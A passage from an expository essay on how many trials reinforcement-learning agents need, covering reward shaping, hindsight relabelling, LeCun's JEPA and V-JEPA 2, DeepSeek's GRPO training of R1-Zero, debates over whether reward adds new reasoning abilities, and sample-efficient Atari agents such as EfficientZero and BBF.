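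The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord applied this reasoning to language models in Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). He estimates that pretraining provides at most 16 bits of information per token at the start and about 3 bits for most of the training. A model trained by reward may generate more than 10,000 tokens on a single maths problem before its answer is marked right or wrong, so it gets less than 0.0001 bits per token. For long software tasks, he guesses that each attempt takes about a million tokens, which gives less than a millionth of a bit per token. He concludes that training by reward on such tasks provides something like a millionth as much information per unit of computation as pretraining.

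Ord cautions that he had to estimate the length of training episodes, because companies seldom publish it. His figures are also upper limits on what a model could learn, and it may learn much less in either kind of training. Giving partial credit would raise the limit for training by reward, though he is not sure that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a finer score.

Some bits are also more useful than others. Whether a program worked almost always matters to someone learning to program, but the exact wording of a careless forum post is hardly useful to anyone. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proves that choosing one of eight finished training runs by their results conveys at most three bits, and notes that this can still correspond to a large difference in score. AlphaZero got at most 1.6 bits from each game's result, which could be a win, a draw or a loss,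 but its search also provided a training target for every position.

The one-bit limit applies only to the reward, and an agent usually receives other information from its environment. A robot that drops a cup has camera images of the fall, and a program that crashes prints an error message. An agent with a world model can learn from both. The limit matters most when the reward is all the agent receives, as when a language model submits an answer to a maths problem.

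Ord hypothesizes that training by reward works well despite these numbers because it makes a model very good at a narrow set of tasks. Pretraining, by contrast, covers every subject people have written about, including thousands that the developers never had in mind. If he is right, the shortage of information will limit a model's breadth, which would hurt a project to build general AI more than one to build a Go champion. His hypothesis concerns pretrained models, so it is only indirect evidence about agents trained from scratch.

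### Ways to make feedback denser

Researchers have many ways to give an agent useful feedback before its first full success, or to help it learn more from each success. The value function is the most familiar, but it doesn't help until the agent has received its first reward.

Reward shaping adds points for progress. A careless bonus can mislead the agent, as happened with the boats that circled to collect points. Laidlaw and colleagues tested a safer form called potential-based shaping. The designer gives every state a score Φ and adds this bonus whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′:

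γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose γ = 1 and Φ is minus the distance in centimetres from the robot's hand to a cup. Moving the hand 3 cm closer earns a bonus of 3 points, and moving it 3 cm away loses 3 points. Moving it in a circle back to where it started earns no net bonus, so the bonus speeds up learning without changing which policy is best.

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) illustrates the need for shaping and presents an alternative. In one example, an agent flips one switch per step in a row of switches, trying to match a target pattern. It receives −1 at every step until it succeeds. With more than about 40 switches, standard methods fail because the agent never matches the target and so receives only −1. A reward that counted the correct switches would fix this, but on more complicated problems a designer may not know how to measure progress.

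The alternative is to relabel failures. If the agent aimed for one pattern but ended the episode on another, the program stores the episode again as if the final pattern had been the target, and recomputes the reward. The failed attempt becomes a successful example of reaching a different target. Since the network takes the target as one of its inputs, it can use such examples to learn how to reach targets in general. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) credits the technique with dramatically increasing the density of positive signals.

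*Hindsight policy gradients* (2017) tested a related method on the switches. With 16 switches, agents without relabelling did no better than chance, while an agent with it learned steadily. With eight, all the agents learned. One version with relabelling learned the task more than 400 batches of episodes sooner than the agents without it, but its policy got worse with further training.

A curriculum starts the agent on easy tasks and makes them harder as it improves. In the 30-choice task, a trainer could set the first 29 choices correctly and leave the agent only the last, which takes two tries on average. The trainer could then leave it the last two, one of which it already knows, and so on back to the first. Learning the whole task would take about 60 attempts, even though the reward still came only at the end. But the trainer would have to know the right answer, or at least be able to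 start the agent close to success, which is easier in a simulator than on a factory floor.

*Hindsight Task Relabelling* (2021) points out that relabelling produces its own curriculum. At first, the relabelled goals are ones a random policy can reach, and they move towards the real goals as the agent improves. But this progress can stall. *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2024) warns that when the real goals are very far from the starting point, the chance of reaching them by random exploration still falls exponentially, and the agent keeps learning only from its failures.

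Curiosity bonuses reward an agent for reaching states it has rarely or never visited. Theorists have analysed algorithms based on the same principle, such as R-MAX, which treats untried actions as if they might be excellent. In an environment without chance events, R-MAX needs no more than about S × A × T steps, according to Laidlaw and colleagues, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and T the number of steps per episode. For the deep-sea grid with 50 rows, this is 2,500 × 2 × 50 = 250,000 steps, or 5,000 episodes, whereas random moves would need about a million billion episodes. In the 30-choice task, though, every partial sequence is a separate state, and visiting all of the roughly one billion states takes no fewer attempts than guessing.

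### Worst cases and ordinary ones

All these bounds describe the hardest environment of a given size, and an ordinary environment may be far easier. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this on 155 environments taken from Atari games, other simple video games and small grid worlds. They listed every state in each environment, then ran PPO, a popular model-free algorithm, for five million steps in each. PPO found the best possible policy in 95 of them.

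One environment was the first 50 steps of Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a busy road. The worst-case formula gives about 10²⁵ training steps, but PPO needed fewer than 1.5 million. Across the environments that PPO solved, the worst-case figure was typically wrong by a factor of about 70 billion.

Laidlaw and colleagues found a simple reason for much of this. Suppose an agent tries each available action, acts at random for the rest of the episode, and records the average return for each action. In about two-thirds of the environments, always choosing the action with the highest average was the best policy. Even random actions do slightly better after a good move than after a bad one, and the agent can detect the difference if it is large enough.

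They turned this into a measure called the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps ahead an agent has to search exhaustively before random play can guide it. If H is the effective horizon, T the length of an episode and A the number of actions, a simple algorithm can find the best policy in about T² × A^H steps. H stays small however long the episode is if every correct action earns a point, but it is about as large as T if only one sequence earns a reward, so the number of steps still grows exponentially with the length of the episode.

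H also stays small if the agent receives all those points together at the end. If the agent in the 30-choice task learned only its total score after each attempt, it could still find the answer in about 31 attempts by changing one choice at a time and checking whether the total went up or down. A late reward is therefore much less of a problem than a reward that gives no credit for being partly right.

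These were short games with at most 18 actions and no chance events, and PPO still failed to find the best policy in 60 of the 155. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) extends the idea to environments with chance. But calculating the effective horizon requires a full table of states, and nobody has one for an environment like a kitchen.

### A better starting point

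A pretrained model that makes each of the 30 choices correctly nine times out of ten gets all of them right in about 4% of attempts, so it needs about 24 attempts on average. Premise 1 does not apply to this model.

The advantage depends on what the model already knows. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) measures this by coverage, which is roughly the number of answers one would have to draw from the pretrained model to get a good one by chance. Training methods that rely on chance can need about that many reward checks. Methods that deliberately search for informative answers can need far fewer, which helps when each check is a slow experiment or a person's judgement. But in the simplified models the paper analyses, computation still has to grow with the coverage number in hard cases. The model has to generate the answers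 even if only a few are checked. A pretrained model that gives the right answer a probability of one in a billion therefore has little advantage over a blank agent.

### What survives

The argument does not show that an agent needs billions of trials. The 30-choice calculation gives a billion only if a single sequence works, partial success earns no reward and the agent knows nothing in advance. Rewarding partial success, or giving the agent a good starting point, cuts the number to a few dozen. Premise 3 does not follow from the first two premises without a further fact about how nearly right attempts are rewarded.

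The objection does hold in a narrower case. If near misses earn nothing, look the same as hopeless failures, and almost never turn into successes by luck, then an agent that learns only by reward needs an enormous number of attempts, however good its algorithm. Some valuable tasks come close to this. For example, a proof of a hard theorem with one false step may earn no more reward than a page of nonsense.

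The remedies also need outside help. Shaping requires someone to recognise progress, and a backward curriculum requires someone to place the agent near the goal. Engineers can supply such help for one task, but general AI would need it for most of the tasks people do. If people wrote it all by hand, the claim that reward alone is enough would be hard to defend.

Defenders can reply that a rich environment provides much of this help by itself. An animal can find crumbs before it learns to hunt, and a child who cannot yet make a sentence can get a drink by pointing at it. This is close to Silver and colleagues' conjecture that learning would not fail in rich natural environments. If they are right, an agent could learn difficult skills by first learning a long series of easier ones, each with its own reward. None of these theorems shows whether a robot or a software agent would find such a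 series in its environment, so we need experiments to estimate the number of trials in premise 3.

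## The view that learning from recorded data must come first

A pretrained agent finds its first rewards far sooner than one that starts untrained, so many researchers think most learning should happen before the agent receives any reward. They disagree about what it should learn from. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, wants it to learn how the world works mainly by watching. The companies that build large language models first train them on human text, then use reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

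### LeCun's cake

In a 2016 talk, LeCun compared intelligence to a cake. Unsupervised learning, in which a system predicts parts of its input from other parts, made up most of the cake. Supervised learning, which uses examples that people have labelled, was the icing, and reinforcement learning was the cherry.

The proportions reflect how much information each kind of learning provides. One second of video contains millions of pixel values to predict, while a reward is a single number. LeCun's agent would already know from watching that a cup falls when someone lets go of it, and would need rewards only for what it could not learn by watching.

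Counting pixels makes this argument look stronger than it is, because most pixels are of no use to a robot. A network that predicts video pixel by pixel has to guess the position of every leaf on a tree. In 2022, LeCun proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) to address this problem. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes it as a shift from reconstructing every detail to learning which aspects of the future are predictable and relevant.

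A JEPA has two main parts. The encoder turns a video into a list of numbers, called a representation. The predictor sees the representation of a video with some patches hidden and guesses the representation of the hidden patches. In simplified form, training reduces this loss:

loss = | predictor(encoder(visible patches)) − encoder′(full video) |

The bars mean the absolute differences between the two lists. If the predictor outputs 0.5 and 0.2 and the correct values are 0.8 and 0.1, the differences are 0.3 and 0.1. If a representation recorded every leaf, the predictor would keep making errors it couldn't reduce, so training favours representations that omit the leaves.

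An encoder that produced the same numbers for every video would also have zero loss but would be useless. The designers guard against this by computing the correct values with encoder′, a slowly changing average of recent versions of the encoder. Training never adjusts encoder′ directly to make the loss smaller.

### A robot that learned without reward

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on robots. The Meta team, which included LeCun, trained an encoder with up to a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video, or about 114 years of continuous viewing.

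Internet video shows what happened, but not which motor commands would make it happen. The team therefore kept the encoder fixed and trained a second network, a 300-million-parameter world model, on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm that people steered by remote control. The world model predicts the representation of the next image from the current image, the arm's position and a movement. The recordings included failed attempts, and the team used no rewards and no labels for what the operator was trying to do.

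To make the robot act, a person gives it a photograph of the desired result. The program samples 800 possible movements and uses the world model to predict the result of each. It keeps the movements whose predicted representations are closest to that of the photograph, samples new movements near them, and repeats this ten times. The robot then makes the best movement, takes another image and plans again. Planning each movement takes about 16 seconds.

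The team tested the system in two laboratories that did not appear in the recordings, and compared it with Octo, a network that imitates recorded robot behaviour. Octo's pretraining used more than a million robot recordings, and the team then trained it further on the whole dataset from which the 62 hours came. These are the average success rates:

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the hand to a position | 100% | 100% |
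| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

Each robot made only ten attempts at each task in each laboratory, so the figures are rough. V-JEPA 2 did better at picking up and placing a cup than at just grasping one, even though the longer task includes a grasp.

The team also compared V-JEPA 2 with Cosmos, a model that generates video and so has to fill in the details that a JEPA leaves out. In the one laboratory where the team did this, Cosmos took four minutes to plan each movement and failed every attempt to pick up and place an object.

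These results support LeCun on short tasks with objects on a table. A million hours of video and 62 hours of robot data replaced the trial and error a blank agent would have needed. But people still helped a good deal. The operators chose sensible movements, and the world model might have learned much less from 62 hours of random ones. For picking and placing, a person also supplied two photographs of intermediate stages. Assran and colleagues report that they tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well, and that prediction errors build up over longer plans.

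The distance to the photograph also serves largely as a reward, because it is used to score every imagined movement. This works when the goal can be photographed, such as a cup on a plate, but not when the goal is a proof that no one has found yet.

### Answers that a program can check

Language-model developers rely on reward more than LeCun does. After pretraining a model on text, they give it problems with verifiable rewards. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, described this training in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company used a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO).

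In one round, the model receives a maths question and writes 16 answers, each a whole episode that begins with the model's reasoning. The answers differ because the model picks each token partly at random. A program compares each final answer with the known solution and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. For programming problems, the program runs the model's code against a set of tests.

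GRPO then converts each reward r into an advantage A, which measures how much better an answer did than the rest of its group:

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes every token in the right answers more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these numbers. If only one answer were right, its advantage would be +3.87, so a rare success has a larger effect than a common one.

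The algorithm keeps the model from changing too fast in two ways. It limits how much a single update can gain by changing a token's probability, and it subtracts a penalty if the model moves far from a reference copy of itself.

The method learns nothing from a question if all 16 answers are wrong, because the mean reward and every advantage are then 0. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this is most likely to happen with the hardest questions, which are also the ones the model could learn the most from.

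DeepSeek trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 updates. Each update used 32 questions with 16 answers per question, so the full run took about 5.3 million trials, counting each answer as one. The model learned to solve difficult maths problems with less than 1% of the billion trials predicted in the objection to reinforcement learning, but it did not start from scratch.

### From one in a billion to one in twenty

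Pretraining reduces the number of trials mostly by raising the chance that an attempt succeeds. An agent that succeeds once in a billion attempts needs about a billion to earn its first reward, while one that succeeds once in 20 needs about 20.

With GRPO, an agent that succeeds once in 20 attempts gets at least one right answer in 56% of its groups of 16. An agent that succeeds once in a billion attempts does so in about one group in 62 million. At DeepSeek's rate of 32 groups per update, it would go through nearly two million updates before learning anything.

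A blank language model would have far worse odds than one in a billion. If it chose at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, its chance of producing one particular ten-token answer would be 1 in 10⁵⁰. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) observe in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution, but only after an astronomical number of samples.

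Foster and colleagues define the head start more exactly. Their coverage number is the largest value, over all questions and answers, of this ratio:

probability of the answer under the best policy / probability under the pretrained model

Suppose the best policy would give the right answer half the time. If the pretrained model gives it once in 20 attempts, the ratio of their success rates is 10. If the model gives it once in a billion attempts, the ratio is 500 million. In hard cases the computation has to grow with this ratio, but the proposed SpannerSampling algorithm limits the growth to a power of the ratio and needs few reward checks.

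Another of their results is more favorable to a weak starting model. Under extra assumptions, an algorithm that explores token by token needs good coverage of each token but not of the whole answer. For a task of 30 yes-or-no choices, a model that guesses at random has a coverage number of about a billion for whole sequences, but only 2 for each choice. The algorithm must be able to restart from a partial answer, which is easy with text. It also needs features of each partial answer whose weighted sum gives the value of that partial answer. A blank network has no such features, and pretraining is an obvious way to get them.

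### What R1-Zero shows

DeepSeek's pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, got 15.6% of answers right on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest. After training by reward, the resulting model, R1-Zero, got 77.9% right, and 86.7% when it answered each problem several times and only its most common answer counted. Both R1-Zero scores are well above the average for people who enter the contest.

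DeepSeek gave the model no human worked solutions in this stage because it suspected that human ways of reasoning might restrict what the model could discover. It rewarded correct final answers and a simple format, and left the reasoning unconstrained. During training, the answers grew longer and the model increasingly checked its own work and tried other approaches.

R1-Zero is therefore good evidence that a model can learn to use long reasoning from reward, without a person demonstrating it. But the model had already been trained on an enormous amount of human text, almost certainly including many worked solutions. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) put the compute used for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at only 3.75% of that used for pretraining.

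R1-Zero was also weak at writing and open-ended questions. Its reasoning was hard to read, and it sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same answer. For the released model, DeepSeek-R1, the company added thousands of examples of readable reasoning, more supervised training and rewards based on human preferences.

### Does reward add abilities or make them reliable?

R1-Zero's rise from 15.6% to 77.9% might mean that the model learned to solve problems it could never solve before, or that it became more consistent on problems it already solved occasionally. Yue and colleagues tried to distinguish between these explanations using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is right.

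Suppose a test has two problems. A pretrained model solves the first in 10% of attempts and the second in 2%, so its pass@1 is 6%. After training by reward, it solves the first in 90% of attempts but never solves the second, which raises its pass@1 to 45%. With 256 attempts per problem, though, the pretrained model almost always solves both, while the reward-trained model still solves only the first.

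Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They compared pretrained models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reward, on tests of maths, programming and visual reasoning. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the pretrained versions overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths test, the pretrained 32-billion-parameter model was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts.

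Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. The team read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in a set of school maths questions. The pretrained model had at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems it solved, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Guessing is also very unlikely to produce a program that passes a full set of tests.

A user who gets one answer at a time still benefits greatly from a model that is right 90% of the time instead of 10%. The finding is more of a problem for anyone who expects reward to take a language model well beyond what it learned from people. Yue and colleagues contrast their results with those in board games, where agents discover new strategies, and suggest that larger training runs, better exploration and longer interaction with an environment might lead to different results.

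Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, examined 20 released models, each made by using reward to train a model that already produced long reasoning. He had every model write eight answers to each of several hundred physics and maths problems, and divided the change in score into parts. The part he calls finishing comes from answering before the token limit. Reliability comes from being right more often when an answer is finished. Reach comes from solving problems on which the starting model finished all eight attempts but got them all wrong, minus the problems where the reverse happened.

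When the token limit was tight, finishing answers within it accounted for 82% of the change. In one comparison, Yang selected problems on which the trained models scored 68% and the starting models 44%. The starting models reached 80% when given a much higher limit. When the starting models had enough tokens, most of the improvement was in reliability, which added about 3 percentage points on average in physics. Reach never added more than 2.1 points. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, and 3.5% held up when he sampled more answers or read the reasoning. This is a preprint by a single researcher, but its results agree with those of Yue and colleagues.

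Other researchers think the training runs in such comparisons were too short. ProRL (2025) trained a model by reward for much longer and reported that it then solved problems its starting model could not solve even with very many attempts. Yang's study includes its successor, ProRL v2, and found that under the 8,000-token limit used in its training, the model's entire gain on physics came from finishing within the limit. Longer training can also go wrong. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), scores on a programming test dropped sharply when the team continued a run unchanged. The team had to replace the reference copy and reset part of the training algorithm before the model could improve again.

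The clearest evidence that reward can produce something new comes from an experiment with a small artificial language. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a network to rewrite strings of letters one rule at a time. They then gave it a reward of 1 for reducing a long string to the right letter within 256 tokens, and 0 otherwise. They made some problems so long that the network could not solve them within that limit by applying one rule at a time.

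On the hardest problems, the pretrained network failed in all 1,024 attempts. After training by reward, it could solve such problems reliably within 16 attempts, although its training had not included any that hard. It did this by using new shortcuts. For example, if one rule turns *ae* into *c* and another turns *bc* into *a*, the network learned to turn *bae* into *a* in a single step. Because the team had written all the rules, it could check that the shortcuts were valid and had not appeared as single steps in the pretraining data. The team found a similar effect when it trained a four-billion-parameter language model to simplify logical circuits.

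Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained a copy of the network to imitate only its own successful answers. This copy improved faster at first and then stalled. An answer can succeed despite containing an invalid step, and imitation reinforces that step along with the valid ones. GRPO compares successes with failures, so steps that are more common in failures become less likely.

These results conflict with Yang's less than they seem. The pretrained network failed mainly because its solutions were too long, and Yang would count much of the improvement as learning to finish. Yet discovering a valid shortcut is surely a new skill, and Yang found few such shortcuts in the released models. When he trained a model himself on a small scale, it learned to finish more often while using half as many backtracking words, such as "wait".

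*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) gives another reason why the two explanations are hard to separate. It argues that training by reward makes a model better at simple steps it can already do, which lets the model combine them into reasoning it could not produce before. For example, a model that gets each step right 60% of the time solves a ten-step problem in about 0.6% of attempts, which is often enough to learn from. If practice on ten-step problems raises its accuracy to 95% per step, a 50-step problem that would have taken more than 100 billion attempts on average now takes about 13. The practice has only made each step more reliable, but the model can now solve problems that were practically out of reach.

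Recorded solutions can also extend what a model learns from reward. In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues found problems that a model rarely or never solved in 256 attempts, showed it a teacher's reasoning for 20 of them, and then trained it by reward. Averaged over five models and three maths tests, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary training by reward lowered it by 0.5 points. The new abilities thus depended on a few dozen worked examples from the teacher.

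On some tasks, nearly all of a model's improvement comes from imitating worked examples. In *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Sagtani and Garg (2026) built a set of 1,877 artificial problems about diagnosing failures in AI training runs. Imitating 1,200 worked solutions raised a model's score on the hard problems from 0.311 to 0.785, while 15 updates of reinforcement learning alone raised it only to 0.314. Adding 60 reinforcement learning updates after the imitation produced no detectable gain on similar problems and a gain of 0.33 points on unfamiliar ones. But 60 updates is far fewer than the 10,400 used for R1-Zero, so longer training might have added more.

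The evidence is mixed on whether reward is the main source of the abilities models gain after pretraining. Reward clearly produces much of the improvement in what a model can do reliably on its first attempt. In the open models researchers have been able to examine, it has rarely produced solutions that the starting model could not find. The experiment with letters shows that reward can produce such solutions, at least when pretraining has supplied the right component skills.

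### How gains grow with more training

If training by reward builds on pretraining, developers also need to know how much it can improve a pretrained model. They can improve a reasoning model by training it more by reward, or by letting it write longer reasoning when it answers a question, which is called scaling inference. Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* compared the two in October 2025, using charts OpenAI had published for o1, its first reasoning model.

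According to Ord's reading of the charts, using 100 times as much inference raised the score on AIME problems from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the gain. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much training. This is consistent with a later chart for the model o3, where the score rose from about 26% to 88% as training increased 10,000-fold.

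Ord argues that developers could afford this only because they started with so little training by reward. If it uses 1% as much computation as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises the total by about 9%. Once it uses as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord estimated that developers were close to this point, and that a gain like that from one numbered GPT model to the next would take a million times as much training by reward.

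Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied in February that the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure is thin. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, pointed out that the o1 charts contain few data points and that OpenAI had removed the numbers from their horizontal axis. OpenAI also had little reason to make this training efficient while it was still a small part of the total. Better algorithms could make the slope much steeper. In one published comparison, a newer method improved more than twice as much as GRPO with each tenfold increase in computation. If OpenAI could double its slope similarly, 100 times more training would improve performance as much as 100 times more inference, which would close the gap Ord describes. But Epoch AI acknowledges that the comparison used far less computation than o1 or o3.

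Epoch AI agrees with Ord that training by reward helps largely by letting models make good use of longer answers, but adds that this lets them solve tasks that no amount of inference could solve before. It also expects long answers to become cheaper, since the price of reaching a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year.

The comparison that Epoch AI cites comes from Khatri and colleagues, who spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on the question of how this training scales. They found that the share of correct answers, R, follows an S-shaped curve as computation C increases:

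R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the computation needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. With made-up values of R₀ = 0.30, A = 0.61, B = 1 and C_mid = 5,000 GPU-hours, the score is about 0.46 after 5,000 GPU-hours, 0.58 after 50,000 and 0.61 after 500,000. The first tenfold increase in computation adds about 13 percentage points and the next adds less than 3.

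The team fitted the curve to the first half of a run of 100,000 GPU-hours, and the curve closely predicted the second half. Its method, ScaleRL, combines the best of the existing techniques the team tested. Some choices, such as the order of the problems, mainly changed how quickly the model approached its ceiling, while others changed the ceiling. In one test, more precise arithmetic in the last layer of the network raised the ceiling, A, from 0.52 to 0.61.

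These curves make it unlikely that a single figure such as 10,000 holds everywhere, because the gain from extra computation depends on how close the model is to its ceiling. Ord himself takes the straight lines in OpenAI's charts to be the middle of a larger S-curve. Each ceiling applies to one model, one training method and one set of maths problems, so it is not a general limit on learning by reward. The starting model also matters a good deal. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, notes that a larger pretrained model overtook the smaller one in the ScaleRL study with a sixth of the computation for training by reward.

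### The missing comparison

By October 2026, training pretrained models on verifiable rewards had become the standard way to improve their mathematical reasoning, according to *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), though researchers were still debating whether this training teaches new abilities. The success of this approach is strong evidence that a system can achieve a lot by learning from people first and then from reward. It is much weaker evidence that reward alone would fail, because a fair test would also need a model trained from scratch by reward with comparable resources.

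R1-Zero is not that test, despite its name. "Zero" means that DeepSeek left out the usual stage of imitating worked answers, but the network had already been pretrained. The models that Yue, Yang and Khatri studied had also been pretrained. Abdulsalam and colleagues started with a random network, but they pretrained it on their artificial language before giving it any reward. When they changed the mix of pretraining examples, the strategies that reward could later develop changed too.

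None of these experiments tries to use reward to teach language to a randomly initialised network. Simply removing the pretraining from R1-Zero would not be an informative test, because a program that checks only finished answers to maths problems would give the untrained network almost nothing but zeros, and under GRPO a network learns nothing from a group of answers that all score zero. A serious attempt would need an environment that rewards much smaller achievements, such as getting another agent to hand over an object by making the right signal. The agent would then have to move from such signals to a human language, which it could learn only from people or from what they have recorded.

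## How many trials agents have needed, and whether the number is falling

Developers usually publish how much experience their agents used, so anyone can check premise 3 of the objection, that an agent must evaluate billions of scenarios, against real training runs. The most famous runs used enormous amounts of experience. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) estimates that a person would need tens of thousands of years of play to match the experience of OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) calculates that a professional playing five games a day would need 11,500 years to play as many games as AlphaZero's 21 million.

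The table uses the same five games a day for AlphaGo Zero. The figure for indoor navigation comes from *DD-PPO* (2019) and assumes that a person takes one second per step. All these runs date from 2015 to 2019.

| Agent | What it learned | Experience | Time for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN (2015) | Atari games, with a separate copy for each | 200 million frames per game | 39 days without a break |
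| AlphaGo Zero, three-day run (2017) | Go | 4.9 million games | 2,700 years |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run (2017) | Go, at a higher level | 29 million games | 15,900 years |
| AlphaZero (2017) | Go | 21 million games | 11,500 years |
| OpenAI Five (2019) | Dota 2 | Probably hundreds of millions of matches, at 45 minutes each | Tens of thousands of years |
| DD-PPO (2019) | Reaching a given point in a simulated building | 2.5 billion steps | 80 years |

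Two other DeepMind projects are harder to place in the table. AlphaStar, which reached the top league of the video game StarCraft II in 2019, began by imitating recorded human games, so its own matches were only part of its training experience. The XLand agents of 2021 trained on a huge variety of generated games in a simulated 3D world and could then play some games they had never encountered.

Only OpenAI Five comes near a billion trials. DD-PPO trained for 2.5 billion steps, but each trial, a walk through a building, takes many steps.

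The totals also depend on how long the developers chose to train, which may be much longer than an agent needs to become useful. The last few percent of performance can take most of the experience. Halfway through its three-day run, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. The navigation agent was still improving after a billion steps, while an earlier study had stopped at 75 million.

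### Two hours of Atari

We can tell whether the number is falling only if the task stays the same. Researchers have used the Atari 100k test, which gives an agent 100,000 steps in each of 26 Atari games. The agent holds each action for four frames, so it gets 400,000 frames, or 111 minutes of play, per game. The professional games tester whose scores serve as the human standard had about two hours of practice.

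The test converts each game's score to a common scale:

(agent's score − random player's score) / (human's score − random player's score)

A random player therefore gets 0% and the human tester 100%. The mean over the 26 games can be misleading. In *Simulus* (2025), a random player scores 0.1 at Boxing, the human 12.1 and the Simulus agent 93.5, which gives the agent 778%. At Alien, the scores are 228, 7,128 and 687, which gives the agent 7%. The mean of these two results is over 390%, although the agent plays Alien far worse than the human. Many researchers therefore also report the median, or the interquartile mean, which leaves out the top and bottom quarters of the results.

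SimPLe, an early program that learned to predict the game's video, had a mean of 33% and a median of 14%. In 2021, Ye and colleagues reported a mean of 194% and a median of 109% for their program, EfficientZero. DQN had played about as well six years earlier, with a mean of 220% and a median of 96%, but it needed 500 times as much play to learn.

### How EfficientZero saved experience

EfficientZero is a version of MuZero, which plans with a learned model of the game. MuZero plays badly after only two hours of experience because it trains the model only to predict rewards, values and the search's recommended actions. Those targets provide too little information to learn an accurate model quickly.

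Ye and colleagues added a step that trains the network to predict its own numerical summary of the next screen, much as a JEPA does with hidden parts of a video. The summary contains at least a few hundred numbers, so the model now improves even when a move earns no reward.

EfficientZero also predicts the total reward over the next few steps, which is easier than predicting the reward at each one. If a player in Pong fails to move towards the ball, anyone can see that the player will lose the point, but it's hard to say in exactly which frame the score will change.

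The last change in EfficientZero was to recalculate the value of positions in old recordings, using the current network and search. If the agent moved its paddle out of a good position early in training and lost the point, the recorded rewards make that position look bad, even though the improved agent would win from it.

### More updates and a larger network

Schwarzer and colleagues' program, BBF, instead plays without searching ahead. Its interquartile mean was above 100% after two hours of play, mainly because it learned more from each stored step.

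DQN updated its network once every four steps, while BBF makes eight updates per step, or about 800,000 in two hours of play. Each update uses a sample of stored steps, so the network trains on the same experience repeatedly. This normally makes a network overfit, or fit its earliest experience so closely that it learns poorly from what comes later.

To prevent this, the team partly resets the network every 40,000 updates, returning the last layers to random values and moving the earlier layers halfway towards random values. The team keeps all the stored experience, so the network can quickly relearn from it. After each reset, the network starts by learning from rewards summed over ten steps, which is fast but imprecise, and gradually shortens this to three.

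These measures let BBF benefit from a much larger network, with 15 layers at four times the usual width. When the team enlarged the network of BBF's predecessor without other changes, the agent's performance collapsed.

Like EfficientZero, BBF predicts its own summaries of future screens, and it did much worse when the team removed the prediction. Both programs still learn from scratch, but some of their efficiency comes from prediction, as LeCun would expect. An agent that learned only from the reward would need more play.

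### Progress since 2023

Wang, Liu and colleagues extended EfficientZero to simulated robot control in *EfficientZero V2* (2024). With 50,000 to 200,000 steps per task, their program beat DreamerV3, a well-known general-purpose agent, on 50 of 66 tasks. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) still names EfficientZero V2 as the best program on the two-hour Atari test. Programs that don't search ahead have scored lower. *Learning Transformer-based World Models with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2025) reported a record for model-based programs of this kind, with a mean score of 162% and a median of 77%, both below EfficientZero's 2021 results.

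Some of the recent progress comes from using more computation. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, trained five copies of BBF's network together and averaged their value estimates, which cancels some of the errors. With two updates per step, this raised the interquartile mean from 84% to 96%, but used about eight times as much computation. A single network of roughly the same total size used 14 times as much and scored only 72%. The five networks together beat ordinary BBF on only 15 of the 26 games.

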